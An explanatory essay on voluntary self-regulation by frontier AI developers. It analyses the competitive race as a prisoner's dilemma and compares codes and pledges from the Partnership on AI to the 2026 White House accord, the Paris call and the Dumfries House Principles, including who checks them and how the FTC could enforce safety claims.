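# Industry self-regulation of AI and the race between developers

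## What industry self-regulation is, and the race it has to hold back

Industry self-regulation is when companies write rules for their own industry and apply them without a legal duty to do so. In artificial intelligence (AI), such a rule may be one company's policy on dangerous models, a code of conduct that several companies say they will follow, or a promise that chief executives sign at a summit. Most of these rules concern frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with contributions from over 100 experts, found that most efforts to manage the risks of these models remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into law.

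Competition makes voluntary rules hard to keep. Testing a model for longer or holding it back delays a developer, and a rival that does neither can use that time to get ahead. A developer's race incentive is the gain it expects from cutting safety work or time to stay ahead. The central dispute about self-regulation in AI is whether companies can keep to rules they write for themselves despite that incentive.

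### From company policy to statute

Forms of regulation differ in how much the state backs them. A policy that a single company writes for itself has the least state backing. Frontier developers publish such policies as safety frameworks, which set out the model capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "Critical" tier for models that could open unprecedented pathways to severe harm. At that tier, the company is to halt further development until its safeguards and security meet a set standard. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Because a company can write and amend its framework on its own, this kind of rule is the easiest to adopt or drop.

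Several companies can instead adopt a common code, often through an industry body, which is an organisation of companies that speaks or sets rules for its members. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made a common set of pledges coordinated by the AI Industry Alliance of China. A member can't quietly rewrite a common code, though it can leave.

The next form of self-regulation is a pledge that a government brokers. Officials bring the companies together and may publish the text, but each company signs a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law obliges it to make. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general).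 *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the outcome as a self-regulatory framework, which seems right even though a president was the host.

Co-regulation means rules that industry drafts wholly or in part and that the law requires, recognises or enforces. The nearest example in AI is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, and more than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025, but the code exists to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether they sign or not. Statute is at the far end of the scale. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, for instance, requires developers in some cases to share information about risks.

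This scale ranks rules by who besides the company can enforce them, so a rule's place on it is a poor guide to how strict the rule is. On paper, OpenAI's own policy contains a duty to stop development, which is much stricter than a duty to disclose.

### Five questions to ask of any code

Two codes on the same rung can still differ enormously. Five questions bring out most of the difference.

1. Who drafts it? Developers know their own systems best, and they also have the most to gain from a lenient text. Smaller companies have a separate worry. Aidan Gomez, founder of the AI company Cohere, asks in Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* whether a handful of market-dominant firms should set safety standards for the entire world.

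2. Who may join, and who has? A capable rival outside the code keeps its full race incentive, and its presence raises the cost of membership for everyone inside.

3. What exactly does it require? "Prudence at the frontier", one of the themes of the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles and a group of technology companies launched in December 2026, leaves nearly everything to the reader. A rule that ties a named test result to a named action leaves much less. Safety frameworks fall somewhere between, and Bengio and colleagues found that they vary in how they define thresholds, how often the company runs its evaluations, and what follows when a model crosses a line.

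4. Who checks? The checker may be the company itself, an external auditor (an outside organisation that examines whether the company's controls exist and work) or a public authority. This is a weak point at present. A developer decides for itself how much risk is acceptable in a new model, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating that decision before release.

5. What does a breach cost? A sanction is any cost that a member bears for breaking a rule, such as a fine, bad publicity or expulsion. Sometimes it is unclear who could commit a breach in the first place. The announcement of the Dumfries principles, Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), names companies whose staff took part in developing the text and does not list signatories.

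The fourth and fifth questions matter most if developers are under pressure to cheat. How strong that pressure is depends on what each developer stands to gain.

### The race as a choice between careful and fast

Developers have their own reasons to be careful, since safer systems tend to sell better and are less likely to cause accidents for which the developer is liable. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that a company guaranteed to be first would invest in safety as far as regulators, liability law and the market rewarded it for doing so. Without that guarantee, the same company may invest less, even under the same laws and with the same customers, because time spent on safety could let a rival finish first. Even with the guarantee, it might invest too little from society's point of view, since many of the harms from AI fall on third parties who neither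 build nor buy the system.

Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* gives a simple example. Suppose OpenAI holds back a new model for six months of extra safety tests, while Anthropic or Google does not slow down. OpenAI may have fallen behind by the end, and it knows this when deciding whether to hold the model back.

The table shows the outcomes for two developers, A and B, who each choose to be careful or fast without seeing the other's choice first. The first number in each cell is what A gets, the second is what B gets, and higher is better.

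| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A is fast** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 5 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. A therefore does better by being fast whatever B does. The table is symmetrical, so the same is true for B. Both go fast and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both being careful.

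Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected. It can arise even when neither developer is reckless or ill-informed, and when both see the better outcome and sincerely want it.

Suppose A and B now sign a pledge to be careful. A's possible payoffs are still 3 or 5 if B keeps its word, and 0 or 1 if B does not. The pledge may change what A expects B to do, but that doesn't change A's best choice, because A does better by going fast whatever B does. If anything, a pledge that A believes makes cheating more attractive, because A gains 2 by going fast against a careful rival and only 1 against a fast one. For a promise to affect the choice, it has to come with something that changes the payoffs, such as a fine, the loss of customers, or a rival's retaliation in the next round.

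The 5 in the table covers two kinds of advantage that a careless developer can gain over a careful one. The first is the lead it takes by moving faster. The second comes from free riding, which means benefiting from a common rule without following it. If most developers are careful and the public comes to trust AI products, a careless developer benefits from that trust too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats the two as separate problems and describes free riding mainly among states, which benefit when other nations restrict dangerous capabilities while keeping their own development advantages. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* classes competitive pressure itself as a collective action problem.

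### Whether the numbers describe AI developers

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The result depends only on their order. A developer does best by going fast against a careful rival, second best when both are careful, third best when both go fast, and worst when it alone is careful. People disagree about whether real developers face payoffs in that order.

By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking Washington to support an international framework that could limit the speed of AI development. The signatories acknowledge that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down alone, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the American outlet Axios. The report calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma. Bengio and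 colleagues are more cautious, writing that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages" and that delaying for extra testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubts that developers are trapped. In the Hindustan Times article, he points out that labs that want to slow down can do so without anyone's approval, and he regards their appeals for government intervention as requests for protection from competition. He is right that no rule forbids a company to slow down. But A in the table is also free to be careful and loses by it, so his point is more about the developers' motives than their payoffs.

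A more direct challenge is to the 0, the payoff for being careful alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that a responsible company can start a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then "become much more interested" in the practice. If careful developers attract better staff and more customers, the payoff for being careful alone is higher than 0. To reverse the choice in the table, though, the benefit would have to add more than 1 point against a fast rival and more than 2 against a careful one. Amodei says the effect is very strong but offers no measure of it. He also has an obvious interest in the claim, and he grants in the same passage that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

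The payoff of 5 for winning is also open to question. Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all called for a slowdown in September 2026 because they feared that the current pace could accidentally cause human extinction. A developer that believes this ought to value winning less, since the winner would die along with everyone else. If that brings the 5 below 3, a developer prefers to be careful as long as it expects its rival to be careful. The situation then becomes an assurance game, in which one developer's credible promise to be careful can give the other a reason to be careful too.

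The table also allows only one decision, made once, between two extremes. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a pause that fits neither row, in which one company stops its capability research, moves the staff to safety research and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. A developer that tried this would risk a limited delay, which is a smaller loss than the permanent 0 in the table. Irving also denies that the game theory is simple. A promise to pause only if others do commits a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which he thinks companies seldom do. Such a promise may therefore be no easier to get than an outright pause, even though it sounds easier.

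The prisoner's dilemma is best read as the hard case for self-regulation, because it is the situation in which promises have the least effect. It is a sensible place to start because enough people inside the industry describe their own position as a prisoner's dilemma.

### From ethics principles to pledges, 2016 to 2026

The first wave of AI rules consisted largely of ethical principles and had little to do with a race between developers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how British legislators between 2016 and 2019 worried about unfair results from systems already in use and left severe harms from future systems to a small AI safety movement. In October 2016 a House of Commons committee voiced concern about bias and concluded that further study should come before regulation. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee considered existing regulation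 sufficient and recommended a voluntary code under which technology companies would tell users when AI played a part in "significant or sensitive decisions". The European Union launched an expert group on AI ethics and regulation that June. In May 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued AI Principles under which AI should be inclusive, human-centred, fair, transparent, safe and accountable. A developer could agree with all of these aims and still choose speed, because the aims came with no test or penalty.

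The later steps came closer to the frontier developers themselves:

- From 2023, several frontier developers published safety frameworks, and in November of that year governments held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England.
- In May 2024, 16 developers made the Seoul commitments.
- In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made their joint pledges.
- By December 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed the EU's code of practice.
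- On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026); Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, names its model as FINRA, which oversees American brokers.
- On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House accord.
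- On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation and warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, as Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports.
- On 3 December 2026, the accord's signatories agreed with American officials to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).
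- On 4 December 2026, the Ditchley Foundation published the Dumfries House Principles, which The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes as guidelines developed with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others.

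## How AI codes and pledges are written, joined, checked and enforced

AI companies have made most of their shared safety promises through nine arrangements. Two are organisations with staff and members. The rest are texts, some only a page long. The newest text, the Dumfries House Principles, seems to have no signatories. The table compares the nine arrangements on the same five questions.

| Arrangement | Who drafted it | Who is in it | What it asks of a company | Who checks | What a breach costs |
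|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, 2016 | Member companies and non-profits | Companies, charities, universities, media groups | Support for broad tenets; its guidance is optional | No outside auditor | No fine |
| White House commitments, 2023 | The White House and the companies | 7 companies at first, later 16 | Eight promises on testing, security and openness | The company | Nothing in the text |
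| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Its member companies | Frontier developers, six by mid-2024 | Joint research and sharing of risk information | No outside auditor | No penalty in its public entry rules |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | G7 governments | Any developer that chooses to report | Eleven actions, from risk testing to labelling AI content | The company reports on itself; the OECD publishes the answers | Nothing in the text |
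| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The British and South Korean governments and the companies | 16 developers at launch | A published safety framework with risk thresholds | The company, with outside help if it chooses | Nothing in the text |
| AI Industry Alliance of China pledges, 2024 | The Alliance and the companies | 17 Chinese companies | Safety teams, testing, data security, openness | Mainly the company | No fine |
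| White House accord, September 2026 | The White House and the companies | 6 American companies | Internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor, a board committee | An auditor that the company hires | Nothing in the text |
| Paris call, November 2026 | A joint text of governments, companies and non-profits | 10 companies, 6 governments, 4 civil-society groups | Common evaluation methods, published findings, compliance with recognised standards | National authorities and independent evaluators, not yet named | Unclear |
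| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | The Ditchley Foundation with company staff | No formal signatories | Ten general principles | Nobody | Nothing |

None of the nine codes and pledges carries a fine, though an American consumer protection law can make a false promise costly. The nine differ in who takes part, how exact the wording is and whether anyone outside the company checks.

### The Partnership on AI and Access Now's resignation

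Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and charities, universities and human rights groups joined over the following years. Companies and non-profits share the seats on its board. This mixed membership addresses the complaint that industry codes are written only by those who sell the product.

Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. Its resignation letter complained that civil society's role was shrinking, and said the group had not found that membership changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also cited the group's campaign for a ban on facial recognition and other biometric tools that allow mass surveillance. A body whose members include sellers of the technology can agree on guidance for careful use much more easily than on a ban, since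 each company can adopt as much of the guidance as it likes.

This account comes from one former member of the Partnership, which had around a hundred members at the time. Still, it gives a fair idea of how little leverage a non-profit has in such a body. Access Now could argue or leave, but neither would oblige Amazon or Google to change a product, and its departure hurt their credibility only slightly, if at all.

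### The Frontier Model Forum, from entry to discipline

The Frontier Model Forum, a narrower body, grew out of a promise to government. In July 2023 seven companies made eight promises to the Biden administration in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, including one to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for shared standards on frontier safety. Five days later four of the seven (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) announced the Forum.

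To join the Forum, a company must build and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety and be willing to take part in joint work. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The requirement to build frontier models excludes nearly everyone, including universities, charities and companies that only use other people's models. The safety requirement is much looser, because the published criteria contain no score or audit that an applicant must pass.

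Members' dues fund the Forum, a non-profit that American tax law classes as a business league, like a chamber of commerce. A business league serves its members' common interests, which will often overlap with the public's interest in safe AI but need not. The founders and several philanthropic donors also put more than $10 million into a separate AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research.

Much of the Forum's work happens in working groups, where specialists from the member companies compare methods on subjects such as biological risk, cyberattacks and the protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). The Forum publishes some of the results as issue briefs and technical reports. Topics in its 2025 reports include how to assess a model for dangerous capabilities, set risk thresholds and design safeguards. The reports describe good practice, but no rule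 requires members to follow them.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an information-sharing agreement. It covers exploitable flaws in models, threats to the models, and new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Suppose a researcher at Google finds a way to word a question that gets past a model's safeguards against helping with a biological weapon. The same wording may well work on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, so a quick warning protects all three. Google loses very little by sending it and can expect similar warnings in return. Sharing information is therefore much easier than promising to slow down, since no member has to give up a lead to take part.

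The Forum's founding announcement and membership criteria cover how companies join. They include no fines, suspensions or procedure for removing a company whose commitment to safety has weakened. The Forum may still be able to discipline members, because associations usually put rules on expulsion in their bylaws, but this does little to reassure outsiders who can't see those rules.

Expulsion would also be awkward to use because it would hurt both the expelled company and the remaining members. The company would lose access to its rivals' warnings, and the members would lose access to the company's. If the company were one of the leading developers, the members would know less about the models most likely to cause trouble. The Forum's public rules do not equip it to police developers, so it is best understood as a place where they pool technical knowledge.

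### The wording of the 2023 and 2024 pledges

The eight White House commitments of 2023 differ greatly in how easily an outsider could tell that a company had broken them. The clearest is a promise to publish a report with every significant new public model, covering the company's safety evaluations, the model's important limitations and the results of adversarial testing. Anybody can see whether such a report exists. The hardest to check are the promises to "prioritize" research on societal risks and to build AI that helps with challenges such as climate change and cancer, and almost any large AI company would probably meet the second of these.

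In their promises on security and testing, the companies agree to let only staff whose jobs require it handle unreleased model weights, and to run programmes against insider threats. They also agree to internal and external red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Testers should look at whether a model makes biological or chemical weapons easier to make, and whether it can find software vulnerabilities, control physical systems or copy itself. Outsiders can't observe most of this work and have to rely on what the companies choose to publish about it.

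Two clauses limit the commitments further. Where a promise mentions particular models, it covers only those that are "overall more powerful" than the company's current best, so a model that was unusually good at hacking but mediocre at everything else could fall outside it. The companies also intended the promises to last only until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The text has no clause on who checks compliance or what happens after a breach. Outside researchers have since tried to score the companies against the commitments.

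Seven companies made the first set of promises in July 2023. Eight more followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published its Hiroshima code in October 2023. The code lists eleven actions for developers to take, including testing for risks throughout a system's life, sharing information about incidents and labelling AI-generated content. It had no reporting system until February 2025, when the OECD opened one in which each company answers a common questionnaire and the OECD publishes the answers. An OECD review later that year drew on reports from 20 organisations.

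A common questionnaire is better than separate press releases because readers can compare what two companies claim about the same practice. But companies fill in the form themselves, the OECD doesn't audit their answers, and a developer that stops filing loses little more than its listing on a website.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 probably contain the strictest sentence in any of the nine arrangements. Each developer promises to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it can't keep the risk below them.

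The weakness is that each company writes and amends the framework containing its thresholds. If a framework forbids the release of a model that gives "substantial" help to someone making a biological weapon, the company's own staff decide what counts as substantial. They could also loosen the wording and then release a model that the old version would have prohibited. The commitments did at least set a deadline, requiring developers to publish their frameworks by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025.

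Unusually for a Chinese developer, Zhipu AI signed at Seoul alongside the leading American companies. Most Chinese developers have made their promises through a domestic body, the AI Industry Alliance of China. The 17 companies that signed its pledges in December 2024 included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and be more open about what their models can do.

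These promises read much like the Western ones, but the Alliance's secretariat is in a research institute under China's industry ministry. Chinese law also already requires many public chatbots to go through a security assessment and register with the authorities. A Chinese company that ignored the pledge might worry less about the Alliance than about the ministry behind it. That could make the pledge more effective than its text suggests, though the pressure to comply would come from the state.

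### The White House accord, from signature to deadlines

Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with Donald Trump in September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so the accord leaves out some American developers that already cooperate on safety.

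The accord is one page long. It begins from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", in the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company then takes on four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should also prevent a model from hacking into other systems.
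2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Readers have disagreed about how firm a promise this is. National Law Review, a legal news site, summarises the accord as a list of things that companies "should" do, which sounds like advice. The Western Journal quotes firmer wording, in which the layers open with plain verbs such as "implement", "empower" and "designate". Near the end the signatories declare that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not anyone requires it, and that is a promise even if a "should" governs the list.

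The companies' promises are fairly modest, however. The auditor has to find out whether controls are operating as intended. If a company decides that two days of testing for biological risk are enough, and its staff test for exactly two days, the control has operated as intended. An auditor who checked only this would have to approve the control, even if two days were far too short. To find the weakness, the auditor would need permission to ask whether the company's plan was good enough, and the accord doesn't clearly give that permission.

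National Law Review lists several other gaps. The accord has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, how independent the auditor must be or what methods to use. It doesn't require the company to publish the results. The company also chooses and pays its own auditor. That is normal in financial auditing, but there the law sets common standards and a public body inspects the auditors of listed companies. The accord also sets no procedure for the board committee to follow, for example when an auditor reports a serious problem in a model about to go on sale.

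The signatories agree to meet regularly to write standards and best practices, which could fill some of the gaps. For now they have no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. It goes further than the earlier White House commitments in one respect, since those asked for outside red-teamers to test models, whereas the accord brings in an outsider to examine the company's controls as a whole. Whether it should give people confidence depends on what the auditors may look at and whom they may tell.

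On 3 December officials and company representatives met again and agreed dates, which CNA sets out from a White House statement. (CNA names SpaceX among the companies at the meeting, where xAI had signed in September.)

| Date | What each company agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
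| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates improve the accord a good deal because it is clear whether a company has an auditor on 31 December, whereas nobody can say precisely when a control becomes "robust". The order is a little strange, though, since a company needs an auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards. If the auditor spent that month helping to write them, it would later be checking its own work. The date for the board committee is also less strict than the others, because a company whose committee never met could still claim to have aimed for a meeting.

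LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the deadlines as binding but reports that the repercussions of missing them, if any, are unknown. "Binding" seems too strong, since Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news outlet Semafor, calls the accord itself nonbinding, and National Law Review finds no penalty in it and no agency to supervise compliance.

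The Super Intelligence Force, the government task force that Trump announced in October, is the closest thing to a supervisor. Its job is to coordinate federal policy and to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It could embarrass a company that missed a deadline by naming it publicly. But that would mean admitting that one of the president's agreements had failed, so officials may prefer to extend the deadline quietly.

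The signatories write that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. As with the 2023 commitments, the companies present their promises as a step toward law.

### Paris and Dumfries House

Six weeks after the accord, a different group of companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies and four civil-society groups. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cohere and the French developer Mistral AI. The declaration remains open to others.

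The Paris call provides for more outside checking than the accord does. Its signatories agree to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, subject to oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reports that the companies also promised to give early warnings and to shut down their systems when things go wrong.

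The promise of strict compliance matters when a government recognises a safety standard without making it compulsory, because a signatory would have agreed in advance to treat the standard as a requirement. Where a standard is already law, companies have to follow it anyway, and where the authorities have set or recognised no standard, there is nothing to comply with. BetaKit reports that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the promise.

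The larger problem is that Google and Meta had not signed at the time of BetaKit's report, and neither had the American or Chinese government. Nvidia and xAI are also missing from the Canadian list. Of the accord's six companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI had also signed the Paris call, so any delay the call caused would affect those two but not Google, Meta or xAI.

The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are much less demanding. They came out of confidential discussions that the Ditchley Foundation had run since September, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). Their stated purpose is to set out human values and limits against which people can judge their choices. The drafters did not intend the principles as a regulatory system.

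Reports differ on whether anybody signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. Freedom Bunker's *Little Time To Lose* (2026) also cites the BBC, but only for the claim that the companies agreed to the principles, and says that none has formally signed. Freedom Bunker is not a strong source, but its version is probably right because it fits the foundation's own announcement, which lists no signatories.

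Parts of the text are more specific than its reputation suggests. According to Freedom Bunker, one principle is that humans must make any decision to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or liberty, and that a ceremonial sign-off isn't enough. A hospital would plainly violate this if its software refused a treatment and a doctor merely clicked "approve", but the hospital took no part in drafting the principles. Other passages call for international agreement on red lines for bioweapons, AI that replicates itself and attacks on critical systems. Only governments can make such an agreement, so a developer can endorse these passages without changing anything it does. The principles also call on developers to address "potential existential risks", as ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports. This does apply to the companies, but the principles include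 no test of whether they have complied.

### When a broken promise becomes a deceptive statement

A voluntary pledge does not usually give customers or rivals grounds to sue. In the United States, a pledge acquires legal force mainly through section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition, enforces it, and states have similar laws. Section 5 doesn't require a company to promise anything about safety, but any claims a company makes about its conduct must not mislead customers.

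In a policy statement of 1983 the FTC set out what it has to prove:

- The company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead.
- The statement would mislead a customer who understood it in a reasonable way.
- The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what the customer chose or did.

The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive, or that anyone lost money.

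A 2012 case against Google shows how a regulator can act on a company's claim to follow an industry code. Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that the browser's default settings would block Google's advertising cookies, the small files that track people across websites. According to the FTC, Google placed the cookies anyway. The agency also alleged that Google had falsely claimed to follow the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry body whose members must disclose how they collect and use data. No law required Google to join that body, but once it told the public that it followed the code, the claim had to be true. Google paid $22.5 million to settle the case and did not admit liability.

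The FTC could obtain that penalty because Google was already under an FTC order from an earlier privacy case. For a first deceptive statement, the agency can normally get an order to stop, and it can seek civil penalties if the company then violates that order. An AI developer not under such an order would usually face little immediate financial risk from a first case.

The three tests would be easiest to apply to the White House accord if a developer made an outright false statement. Suppose a developer announces on 31 December that it has hired an independent auditor and repeats this in its sales material, but has hired nobody. The statement is false, and a reasonable customer would believe it. The FTC generally treats explicit claims and claims about safety as material, and a bank choosing an AI system would very likely care whether the developer had hired an auditor.

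The FTC would have a harder case if the developer did hire an auditor but gave it almost no access to the models. The agency would have to show that customers took "independent auditor" to mean more than the company delivered, and the accord doesn't define the term. A claim to have "robust" controls would be harder still to disprove, since the company could argue that the word is ordinary praise with no exact meaning.

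A promise to hire an auditor by a certain date isn't deceptive merely because the company misses the deadline. The FTC would need evidence that the company never intended to hire an auditor, had no reasonable basis for promising one, or went on presenting itself as compliant after the date had passed. Internal emails might prove either of the first two, and the company's website might prove the third. The company could argue that it made the promise to the president in a political setting and that no customer relied on it. That argument would be considerably weaker if the company had repeated the promise in its advertising.

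Some parts of the older pledges are better targets. If a developer advertised that it followed the 2023 commitments but released a major model without the promised report, anyone could check its claim. The same would be true if a company publicly followed the Seoul commitments and told customers that a model was below its risk threshold when its own tests had found the opposite. The Dumfries House Principles offer almost no such targets, because a company that never signed a text has not clearly said that it follows it.

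Section 5 gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, such as a promise to be prudent, that can't be shown to be false. A developer that names a date, a test and an auditor makes three statements that could turn out to be false. Section 5 can therefore discourage the precise commitments that would be most useful to outsiders, even as it makes existing ones more credible.

Enforcement also depends on the FTC deciding to spend time on a case, because private citizens and competitors can't sue under section 5. And if a rival pulls ahead, a developer can announce that it no longer follows a pledge, correct its website and sales material, and carry on. What it tells customers from then on is true, so the law against deception no longer governs how carefully it builds its models.

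## The case for letting the industry write its own rules

The law does little to hold developers to their pledges, so supporters of self-regulation need other reasons to expect good rules and careful companies. They give four: developers know their systems best, the industry can revise a code quickly, legislators can learn from what companies try, and the market rewards safer companies. Some supporters want industry rules instead of new laws, while others want them as a step toward laws.

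Donald Trump wants the industry's own rules instead of new laws. On the day of the accord, he praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing" and said "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Under this approach, companies would decide how to build their models, and the government would step in when somebody broke an existing law.

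Mark Zuckerberg puts more weight on the companies' own interests. In a post two weeks before the accord, he wrote that each developer has both a duty and a motive to go no faster than safe training allows, and can do this without waiting for the others. ETV Bharat reproduces the post in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, is friendly to self-regulation but has reservations. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the companies' joint commitment with the White House "in many ways a positive step". He likes its flexibility and its use of expert auditors, and he looks to the FTC to enforce the companies' public promises, but he questions how long voluntary rules will last. Londono (2026) also argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that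 a federal statute could help consumers and industry, provided it overrides the patchwork of state rules.

Dario Amodei has made the most detailed case for voluntary action, but he also writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the line and calls it conclusive.

### What developers know

The people who train a model see its failed runs, half-finished versions and unpublished test results. They are also better placed to judge which precautions would help. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could not act as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way, so researchers would have learned little by studying them for longer. Whether or not he is right, few legislators could have made that judgment.

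Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, goes further. According to ETV Bharat, he sees safety as an engineering issue rather than a legal one and believes humans can control AI systems because humans build them. But calling safety an engineering issue doesn't show that regulation is unnecessary. Aircraft safety is an engineering issue too, and aircraft still have to pass official inspection. Amodei uses the same comparison to argue for an AI regulator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

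The gap in knowledge also makes developers hard to supervise. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, point out that the staff who carry out a company's safety framework know far more about it than almost anyone else, including the company's own directors. The knowledge that qualifies those staff to write the rules could also help them hide a breach. The expertise argument therefore supports giving developers a large part in drafting the rules, but it is a poor reason to let each developer check its own compliance.

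Elon Musk's partial answer is that rivals can do the checking. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reports that he described the accord as "grading each other's homework" and said this was better than each company assessing only its own. A rival's engineers would understand what they were checking and have a motive to find faults, and they would also know that their own company would be checked in turn.

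### How fast a code can change

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. A legislature can easily spend four years on a single bill. In four years, Amodei writes, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Companies can act much faster than legislators. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing access close to an employee's. By the end of November it had begun working with them. Stanton reports that federal legislation, meanwhile, had largely stalled.

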